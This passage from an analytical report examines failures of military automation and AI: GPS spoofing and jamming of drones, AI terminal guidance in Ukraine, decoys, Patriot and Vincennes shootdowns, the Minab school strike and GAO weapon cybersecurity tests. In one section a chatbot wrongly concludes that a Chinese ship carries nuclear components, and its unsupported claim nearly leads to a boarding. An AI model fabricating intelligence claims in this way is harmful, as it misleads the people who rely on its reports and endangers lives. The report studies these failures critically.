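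The Texas test also showed that partial protection can fail. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored the GPS height, which should have made a false climb harmless. However, its software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, which let the false signal in. To know what a spoofed signal can do, a designer has to trace every way the software uses it. Shepard and colleagues recommend detecting the false signal and switching to a mode that doesn't use GPS, though they warn that no defence is foolproof.

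### Jamming in Ukraine

Most small first-person-view drones in Ukraine, which a pilot steers through a live video feed, miss or never arrive. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* cites operators as saying that 10–15% of missions with cheap drones succeed, and 30–50% with highly skilled pilots. Jamming is a major cause of failure, but hills and buildings also block the signal, the video can lag by two or three seconds, and moving targets are hard to hit. Nobody has published a reliable breakdown of these causes, so the share of failures due to jamming is unknown.

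Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of about 200–300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt whole areas. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a 60 km-wide belt of jamming along the border. Ukrainian jammers also frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones, according to Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces.

Skydio's X2, an American drone, did badly in 2022 because it used fixed radio frequencies. Skydio had built it to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which, like those for the Predator's video, were written for an earlier enemy. The military then expected to fight in Iraq and Afghanistan, against opponents with little jamming equipment. Skydio says it had warned of the problem.

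Many Ukrainian developers responded by having the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a target on the video and locks on, usually from up to a kilometre away, outside the jammer's range. A small computer on the drone then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. One company's module costs $50 to $100. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its purchases. According to Breaking Defense (2025), CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

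### How often guided drones hit

CSIS reports that onboard guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to 70–80%, which it summarises as three to four times better. That multiple fits a starting rate near 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be at least sevenfold, while the rate with guidance is only about 1.4 to 2.7 times that of highly skilled pilots. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making an average pilot as good as an expert, as well as from resisting jamming.

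The figures come from interviews with officials and with manufacturers, who have a commercial interest in selling the drones. A fair comparison would count every launch. If the lower figure includes drones that crashed on the way and the higher one counts only drones that had locked on to a target, some of the apparent improvement comes from the difference in counting.

Jamming also makes it harder to tell whether a strike succeeded. One maker of targeting software, whose company had delivered over 10,000 units to drone manufacturers, told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that heavy jamming around valuable targets often prevented visual confirmation. He could say that three tanks were "definitely destroyed", along with many logistics targets. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided strikes and sees 40 hits and 10 misses, but loses video of the other 50. The true hit rate could be anywhere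 from 40% to 90%, but a maker who counts only the 50 strikes with a visible outcome would report 80%.

Claims conflict about whether AI drones can hit moving targets. CSIS describes one guidance system whose makers say it can hit targets moving at up to 80 km/h, and another with a limit of 64 km/h. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the country's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Both accounts may be accurate if the makers' figures come from the best product in good conditions. Even a hit may not destroy the target. Operators expect guided drones to strike within a "reasonable" radius, so a drone may hit a tank where its armour is thickest.

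These rates also don't include how often a guided drone hits something other than the target its pilot chose, which is the error that matters most for unintended engagements. Neither the makers nor the Ukrainian military seem to have published that figure.

### What changes when the link no longer matters

A drone that locks on to a truck from 1 km away and flies at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to arrive. If a jammer cuts the link 300 metres from the truck, the pilot has the first 25 seconds to notice a mistake and steer away, but nobody can intervene in the last 11 seconds, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck.

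A drone without onboard guidance is usually wasted when it loses its link to the operator, although a drifting explosive can still hurt someone. A drone with onboard guidance continues its attack, and it can kill the wrong people if its lock slips from, say, a truck to an ambulance. Guidance therefore produces many hits where the drone would otherwise have hit nothing, but an unknown number of those hits may be on the wrong target.

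The pilot has still chosen the individual target, so under the Pentagon's directive this is a semi-autonomous weapon. Some Ukrainian drones now leave more of the choice to software. According to Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no operator confirms the target, the Hornet fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon.

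The chances of recalling a drone fall much further over long distances. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an expert warns that a drone flying 200 km by itself could suffer an error on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians. At 200 km/h, that flight takes an hour. Troops may advance or refugees arrive in that time, and headquarters can't update a drone that has no communications link.

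The drone also depends more on what its model has learned. One Ukrainian recogniser, ZIR, has categories for tanks and artillery as well as civilian cars and minivans. A correct label of "minivan" does not show whether soldiers or a family are inside. A pilot might look for other clues, but software needs a rule for that case. A rule that permits attacks on any vehicle on a supply road would be a misspecified goal.

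A drone can work out its position without GPS, which an enemy can jam, by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images or by tracking how the scene moves. But the camera has to pick out enough features on the ground. Skydio's method at first worked only below 30 metres for this reason, though the company later extended it to 300 metres. Fog, snow and darkness can still hide the features.

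Onboard guidance is worth the risk against a tank in an open field, where there is little else to hit. It's riskier on the supply routes where Ukraine uses the Hornet, because civilians probably drive there too.

Capture becomes more important because the drone carries the model. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy captured hardware in weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt their software, and one widely used system requires a PIN before it will target anything. Encryption slows copying but protects less well against deception, because RAND's attackers did serious damage to an image model without inside knowledge of it.

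### Decoys and the question of who was deceived

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and false artillery. CSIS says AI can spot decoys that fool the human eye, but it also lists decoys among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. Both can be true if a model recognizes decoys that resemble its training examples but often misses new ones. CSIS gives no detection rate for either kind, but says engineers frequently retrain their models as decoys and camouflage change.

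A successful decoy is not by itself evidence that an enemy deceived a learned model. If a drone destroys an inflatable tank, the pilot may have chosen the target and used software only to track it, an analyst may have marked it on a map the day before, or recognition software may have suggested it. Footage of the explosion looks the same in each case, so investigators would need the record of who or what first identified the target.

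A second type of sensor can help identify decoys. Skydio's newer drone carries a thermal camera that lets operators judge whether a vehicle has been running recently. An inflatable tank has no warm engine, though an enemy could put a heater inside it.

### How quickly each side adapts

The time needed to adapt depends on what has to change. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones and AI to recognise aircraft and missiles by their sound. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings. They can then update every station remotely, so the drone has only a brief advantage.

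Changes to equipment take longer. An Estonian team's device, tuned for Ukraine, was obsolete within three months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. The team turned to a neural network that navigates by camera when jamming blocks every radio and satellite link. Skydio made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement for its vulnerable drone.

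Russia has recently reduced the effect of jamming without giving its weapons more autonomy. UA.News' *Russian KABs have become more accurate* describes a study of Russia's satellite-guided bombs by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua. In late 2025 and early 2026, Russia began fitting more of them with antennas that separate real satellite signals from jamming. Early versions of these antennas had four elements, and many now have 16. More elements let a bomb reject interference from more directions, so the defender needs more jammers in different places.

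Texty's journalists looked for the effect in satellite images. Near Selidovo in 2025, bombs hit the tree lines where troops shelter 1.3 times as often as randomly scattered bombs would have. Near Malaya Tokmachka in 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and about 3.5. This fits a soldier's account that bombs used to fall mostly in fields. But the study compares two places a year apart, and Russian planners may also have aimed at trees more often or had better information about where troops were hiding. The antennas probably caused some of the improvement, but the images can't show how much.

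### The 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. Within a day, navigation systems on ships in the region falsely placed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) cites the shipping intelligence firm Windward, which counted more than 1,100 affected commercial ships that day. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and March 3, so the two firms must define interference differently. By either count, the interference affected many ships that were not its target. Armed forces use jamming to defend against drones and missiles, but it also disrupts everyone else nearby.

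Military software could inherit these errors. Ships broadcast their identity and position to avoid collisions, and a decision-support system might use the broadcasts to tell a tanker from a warship. On February 28, such a system would have placed some tankers on dry land and shown an unidentified ship at each one's real position.

American forces faced interference too. International Business Times' *Iran's Space Capabilities Are Growing, With U.S. Forces Facing 'Jamming'* (2026) describes a Pentagon report on Iran's expanding electronic warfare, including GPS jamming. Jamming does not necessarily make a weapon miss its target, and neither side has much reason to publish how often it did.

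All sides used deception. Before the war, US warplanes parked in southern Israel to distract Iran while Israeli jets prepared to take off from a base in the north, according to Michigan Public (2026). Wreckage is the clearest evidence in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) that American forces were using air-launched decoys over Iran. It does not prove that the decoys fooled Iranian air defences.

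The Pentagon claimed to have struck more than 11,000 Iranian targets in five weeks, but according to US intelligence reports, decoys and hidden equipment kept analysts from determining how much Iran had lost. Militarnyi's *US Intelligence* and i24NEWS's *Iran retains significant missile capability despite weeks of US-led strikes* both relay this from the New York Times, so they count as one source. Decoys mislabelled as launchers in strike footage could also corrupt the training data of later target-recognition models.

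Stories about decoys are also useful propaganda. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, claims that American strike videos show hits on crates, abandoned boats and decoys. People also shared satellite-style pictures of aircraft painted on an Iranian airfield, supposedly to attract bombs. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral "Satellite" Images* found that AI had generated them, and SeeCheck's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* reached the same conclusion about a picture of a strike on such an aircraft. According to Ynetnews' *Not just missiles and jets*, the Tehran Times published a fake image of a destroyed American radar, made by editing a year-old satellite photo of Bahrain.

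The United States has been secretive about its own losses. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at US military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. BBC Verify counted 24 MQ-9 Reaper drones among the aircraft destroyed or damaged, according to Raw Story's *Satellite images reveal Iran has hit US military bases*. The Pentagon declined to comment, citing operational security, and the government asked the satellite company Planet to restrict new images of the region indefinitely.

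Designers can't learn what went wrong with any of the 24 lost Reapers from the total alone. Some may have been hit by missiles on the ground, and others may have been shot down or lost their links. Satellite images can show a burnt hangar but not a drone that lost its signal and fell into the sea, so outside counts probably miss many of the losses from which designers could learn most about jamming.

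## Accidents and near misses

Accident investigators can give designers detailed evidence about a failure, because they can question the crew, examine the wreckage and replay what the computers recorded. Some of the fullest public accounts concern Patriot, an American air defence system whose batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people.

### A Tornado over Kuwait

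Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary. But a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

On the night of March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no answer. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

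The Patriot crew had obeyed their rules of engagement. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, nearly all of them in place before the aircraft appeared on the crew's screen. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. It was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted it. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

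Identification failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not display, and there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery could check the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from its headquarters, not that it fired without people. The inquiry concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although Mode 1 might not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

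The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Tornado's crew had followed the published speed and height procedures, but those procedures did not allow for the positions of the Patriot batteries. There was also a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the crew could not follow it because they did not know theirs had failed.

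US Central Command concluded from its own investigation that the transponder's failure had led to the misidentification, and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The British account is more useful to a designer because some transponders are bound to fail in a large war. If engineers repaired only this one, the software would still mistake the next silent aircraft on the same path for a missile.

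### The second aircraft

Eleven days later, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, near Karbala. In his last email home, White had named American Patriots as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). Two batteries had mistaken his aircraft for an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. The official summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The summary took more than 20 months to appear, partly because the head of Central Command had asked for a review of the findings, according to a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database.

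The Defense Science Board examined both shootdowns and found three weaknesses. The encrypted IFF signal had worked very poorly in the war, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share what they detected, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had taught operators to trust the software.

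Automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow to judge each track. In the actual war, Patriot engaged ballistic missiles nine times in 30 days, while the coalition flew about 41,000 flights. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a very low rate of false alarms could do serious harm, as with the classifier on patrol near an air route.

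The designers would have been unlikely to find this problem by counting errors in trials. With 60 Patriot units in the theatre, the board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions. If every unit had seen every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings, with one shootdown for every 1.2 million. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 friendly tracks would have had a 99% chance of showing no errors. Most units saw only some of the flights, so the true rate was higher, but even if it was ten times as high, the trial would have had a 92% chance of showing none.

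The designers could have found the problem behind the Tornado's loss by asking what the software would do with a friendly aircraft that descended towards a battery while its transponder was not responding. Exercises had shown that IFF failed, the designers could read the classification criteria in the software, and aircraft have to descend to land. The missing communications equipment was harder to predict in detail, but designers could reasonably have expected some units to go to war without everything they needed.

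### When the machine was right

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over Patriot, but operator control can also fail, as it did aboard the cruiser USS Vincennes. In July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members took it for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy's investigators discovered the discrepancy by comparing the crew's accounts with the recordings.

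The system's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen during a battle. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses both Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns in its chapter on the operator's role in targeting decisions. In both cases, a person had the authority to hold fire but lacked usable information about what was in the sky.

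Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output with too little checking. People may act on a wrong answer or miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado acted on a wrong answer, though "bias" is a slightly unfair word for soldiers who followed their training. The Vincennes crew made the opposite mistake and overlooked correct data. If designers responded to the Patriot cases only by telling operators to be more sceptical, they could therefore make a repeat of the Vincennes more likely. Operators need an independent way to tell when the machine is wrong, such as a second source of identification.

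Paul Scharre wrote in his preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the US military could draw on decades of experience with automation as it adopted more advanced systems. Even so, both forms of automation bias seem to have played a part in American operations during the 2026 war with Iran.

### A nuclear cargo that did not exist

That spring, a US military analyst asked a chatbot to interpret intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst did not catch the error, used AI again to format the claim as a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

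U.S. commanders prepared to stop and board a Chinese ship because they believed a report whose contents a chatbot had produced. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role, and halted the operation. CNN reported the case in September 2026, citing four unnamed sources, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

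There is no published investigation. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. Which kind of product it was may matter little. A former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the intelligence about the ship originated, responded to CNN's questions.

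Business Today attributes the mistake to automation bias in analysts under extreme time pressure. That may explain the analyst's mistake, but TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear whether the analyst knew the chatbot had added an interpretation of its own, or what checks anyone made before the report went out. Automation bias explains the commanders' mistake less well, because they apparently didn't know that a machine had written the report and were trusting a colleague and a familiar format. The standard format hid the claim's origin and made it look as though a trained analyst had weighed the evidence.

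This case is closest to what this report calls a goal failure. No enemy was involved, and a language model that has learned to produce plausible text has not necessarily learned to report only what the evidence supports. Nobody could have predicted this particular false claim, but a designer could have foreseen that some false claims would reach commanders if reports didn't have to show which statements came from AI. By 2026 it was common knowledge that chatbots make things up, and CNN's sources said that comparable errors had already happened. If each claim had been linked to the original document, a reader could have checked the manifest before any aircraft took off.

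CNN's sources also said that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. A person caught this mistake, but very late, and it isn't clear whether a routine check prompted the closer look or somebody happened to have doubts.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iranian forces, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have.

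Counts of the dead differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). Iranian state media give 168 in *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (PressTV, 2026). The prosecutor's figure of 120 covers only students, which may explain why Bloomberg's count of children is slightly higher.

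The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* describes how the entry became outdated. By about 2017, commercial satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the compound. Images from 2018 showed bright paint, a football field and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system not connected to the targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff reviewed the building again in later years without updating the entry.

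The New York Times had reported that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show the football field already there seven years before the strike. The officials' images may have been older than reported or less detailed, or the officials may have misread them.

Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that preparing a list of proposed targets could take hours in earlier conflicts, but that staff used Maven to do much of this work in minutes before the attack on Iran. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near a target, and none of their members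 reviewed the Minab site.

Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike, according to unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Those officials are the only public source for the findings, so the many news stories that repeat them are not independent confirmation. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had been almost complete for months, but that advisers to the defense secretary wanted to hold back the report until after the November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on, and it does not appear to have published the report since. A bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the bill would have little effect while the Pentagon says the investigation isn't complete.

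A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which had received the report, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

The disagreement over AI is about what Maven was supposed to do. Some Central Command staff relied on it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, according to the officials. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in it, The Free Press Journal reports. The company also said that nothing showed its software was to blame. Nothing public suggests that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Both accounts could be true, because the software may have worked as its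 contract required while its users believed that it was also checking the data. This would be the second kind of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Palantir's answer only partly settles the question, because a company that sells a tool for preparing targets in minutes can expect busy staff to skip checks that the tool appears to make, whatever the contract says. The military's own doctrine also encourages staff to expect AI to make such checks. The revised targeting doctrine that NDTV describes warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but it also says that AI may compare target data from several sources "to corroborate veracity". The Pentagon approved that text in April, several weeks after the strike.

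Designers could have foreseen that some entries in a database of fixed sites would go out of date, since buildings change hands. They could have shown the date of the last review beside each target, or kept old entries off strike lists until someone had checked a recent image. Targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing entries with public websites such as Google Maps. That would probably have been worth trying for Minab, where the school operated openly, but it wouldn't help with civilian buildings missing from public maps.

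### What a few accidents can show

A well-investigated accident shows that a particular series of events can happen and where someone could have stopped it. The Tornado might have survived if its transponder had worked, if the Patriot software had used a narrower definition of a missile, or if the Patriot crew had waited to fire. But a designer can't learn from this which repair would save the most lives, because the next accident may involve a different combination of faults. Preventing the accident at Minab would have required different repairs, since the missiles hit the place the planners had chosen.

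Accidents are much less useful for estimating how often a system fails. The two Patriot shootdowns amount to one for about every 20,000 coalition flights, but also to two of the 11 engagements that the Defense Science Board describes, or 18%. A pilot would care more about the first figure, and an officer deciding whether to trust a Patriot alarm would care more about the second. Even if everyone agreed on what to count, two events are statistically compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from one shootdown in every four such wars to seven in each. That range also assumes that the shootdowns were independent, which is doubtful because they happened in one campaign and shared some causes.

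Even the number of the chatbot's failures is unknown. The Pentagon said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its GenAI.mil service, entering tens of millions of prompts in five months, according to TechRadar. Nobody has published how many answers contained serious errors or how many of those were formally reported. It also isn't known whether this analyst used that service. The public learned of the ship because people talked to CNN. If a false report had led only to a wasted patrol, probably nobody outside the military would have heard of it.

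Hindsight bias makes a failure look more predictable once people know about it. The analyst's note from 2019 now looks like an obvious warning because investigators knew which building to look up. Suppose the system held notes about changes at 500 sites, five of which had become civilian. An investigator who starts from the ruined school finds one note, which is correct, while a planner before the war would have had to check all 500, including 495 that would not have ruled out a strike. Longer histories have the same problem. Scott McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado shootdown includes a step on how a system migrates to a high-risk state, which is much easier to recognise when the analyst knows where the migration ended.

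One way to correct for hindsight is to look for warnings written before the accident and ask whether they had reached anyone who could act on them. Patriot's IFF problem clearly passes this test because it had appeared in many exercises. The Minab note was specific but apparently never reached the people who prepared the targets, so it is evidence of poor database design more than of poor judgement by the planners. Another way is to search for the same fault elsewhere without using knowledge of the accident. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it had already identified some anomalies, which suggests that others could have found such errors before the strike. The reports don't say how many of those anomalies were real mistakes or how many valid targets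 the function also flagged.

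## Official tests and audits

Government testers try to make a weapon fail before an enemy does, and auditors check what the testers found and whether anyone acted on it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the fullest public account of such tests on American weapons, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018).

GAO's auditors read the Pentagon's own reports on cybersecurity tests of selected weapons from 2012 to 2017, but did not attack any weapons themselves. They also interviewed testers, the National Security Agency and officials from nine major programmes. They chose the nine to cover every service, not at random, so the interviews don't represent all programmes. The public version of the report doesn't name the weapons. Most were still in development, and engineers may have fixed some faults before troops received the weapons.

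GAO's review concerns ordinary software, but learned models run on ordinary computers and networks. RAND's reassuring conclusion about adversarial patches applied only while the enemy stayed outside the network, and the testers in that review generally got inside.

### How easily testers took control

Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. A test team of two needed an hour to get into one system and a day to take full control of it. Another team could watch the operators' screens live and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

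Few of these attacks took much skill. Several programmes had installed commercial or open-source software without changing the default password, so testers looked it up on the internet. Just scanning some systems, which most attackers would do first, caused parts of them to shut down. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time taken to guess a password is a poor measure of security, because an enemy with months to spend doesn't care whether it takes hours or days. The official is right, which also means that a password that took longer to guess is little evidence that a system was secure.

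The operators' failure to notice intrusions may be harder to fix than the passwords. One team worked unnoticed for several weeks, and operators missed another that was deliberately noisy. One alarm correctly detected the intruders, but operators ignored it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system, which left them unable to tell a compromise from a malfunction.

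Programmes did not always fix the faults that testers found. One programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment, and testers used the remaining ones to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but that, for some reason, nobody had put it in place, and they blamed the contractor.

Some programme officials considered the tests unrealistic because the testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real enemies have more time and money than testers, and that the extra access helps make up for this. The reply is convincing because most assessments lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers also could not attack some contractors' networks, and the tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts. The Pentagon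 therefore probably knew of only a fraction of its weapons' vulnerabilities.

### Why security came late

Until around 2014, the Pentagon concentrated on protecting its office networks and paid little attention to the computers inside weapons. Under its main policy on requirements, programmes did not have to treat resistance to cyber-attack as an essential capability. Many weapons therefore began with no high-level security requirement, so their programme offices tried to avoid security tests.

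Officials also told GAO that weapons were safer than other computers because they usually had no direct connection to the internet. But an attacker may be able to use a radio or radar receiver, since it also takes in signals from outside. The Pentagon had made a similar mistake with the Predator's unencrypted video.

Adding security after a weapon has been designed is slow and expensive. One weapons programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of their release, but the weapon was so complex that fully testing a patch could take months. An untested patch could introduce a dangerous fault, but the weapon remained in use with a known weakness until the patch was installed. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had an entire generation of weapons designed without adequate attention to cybersecurity.

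GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing or planning more security testing during development, but it also found gaps in their contracts. GAO looked at five programmes: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Three had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded the contract, according to Defense Daily, and none of the contracts set criteria for deciding whether the finished product met such requirements. A contractor is responsible only for what its contract says. After the Minab strike, Palantir took the same position on checking data.

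In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons, including involving testers earlier and repeating tests as a design changes. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### The Army's memo about its own software

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a newer system than the older weapons in GAO's review, and it was designed when security was already a known concern. It connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and Anduril and Palantir are among the companies building it. Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), an internal Army memo then said that the system should be treated as a "very high risk".

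Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed the memo on September 5, 2025. *Battlefield Systems by Palantir, Anduril Panned by Army* quotes this passage from it: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." Any authorised user could reach all the data, and the system did not log what users did. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* reports that several applications from other companies had serious vulnerabilities. If someone altered the data behind an AI system's targeting recommendation on such a network, investigators would have little chance of finding out who had done it without logs.

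Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army said it had mitigated the risks. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said most problems took days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work. Palantir said the assessment had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform, and Anduril said the memo described an outdated version.

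The case is partly a success for testing, because the Army found the faults before the planned expansion of the system to a whole division. But nobody seems to have published an independent retest, and the people running the programme that left 19 of its 20 weaknesses uncorrected also believed they had a solution. If the repairs took only days or weeks, the rush to build a prototype was a weak reason for leaving out such basic controls.

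NGC2 moved from prototyping to delivery in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). By August it included more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army leaders say that cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning and kept out vendors that could not meet the requirements (Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026)). The memo makes it hard to accept that cybersecurity shaped the platform from the beginning. Screening vendors is a sensible response to the problems the memo described in other companies' applications, but each new vendor gives the Army more software to check.

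### Drone boats and a fire in Oregon

Physical trials in 2025 went wrong more visibly. Reuters reported in August that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California in July, and that another maker's boat had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen drone boats had failed in an earlier Navy test involving Anduril's software, and that sailors had warned of a possible loss of life. The newspaper also reported that a trial of Anvil, Anduril's counter-drone system, had started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

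Anduril replied that such setbacks are a normal part of developing weapons and do not point to an underlying flaw, since trials exist to find faults. That is a fair defence of failing in a trial. A stall off California is much less serious than one in a war, and engineers can recover the boat and read its records. But the defence is valid only if the makers correct the faults and someone repeats the trial before forces rely on the system.

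The number of boats that failed is also a poor guide to how often such boats fail. If a dozen boats stop because of the same software fault, engineers have learned about only one fault. These incidents appear to be malfunctions, so they provide little evidence about failures caused by an enemy or a badly chosen goal.

### The Pentagon's operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. The services run most of the tests, while DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results.

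DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says more about gaps in AI testing resources than about how well AI systems perform. It lists AI among the fields that need sustained investment in test facilities, both to test American weapons and to imitate an enemy's. It also calls for better measurement of operators' workload and frustration as AI use spreads. During the year, DOT&E completed a report for a Senate committee about testing whether AI systems can survive attack. The annual report has individual entries for dozens of programmes, but none for Maven or NGC2.

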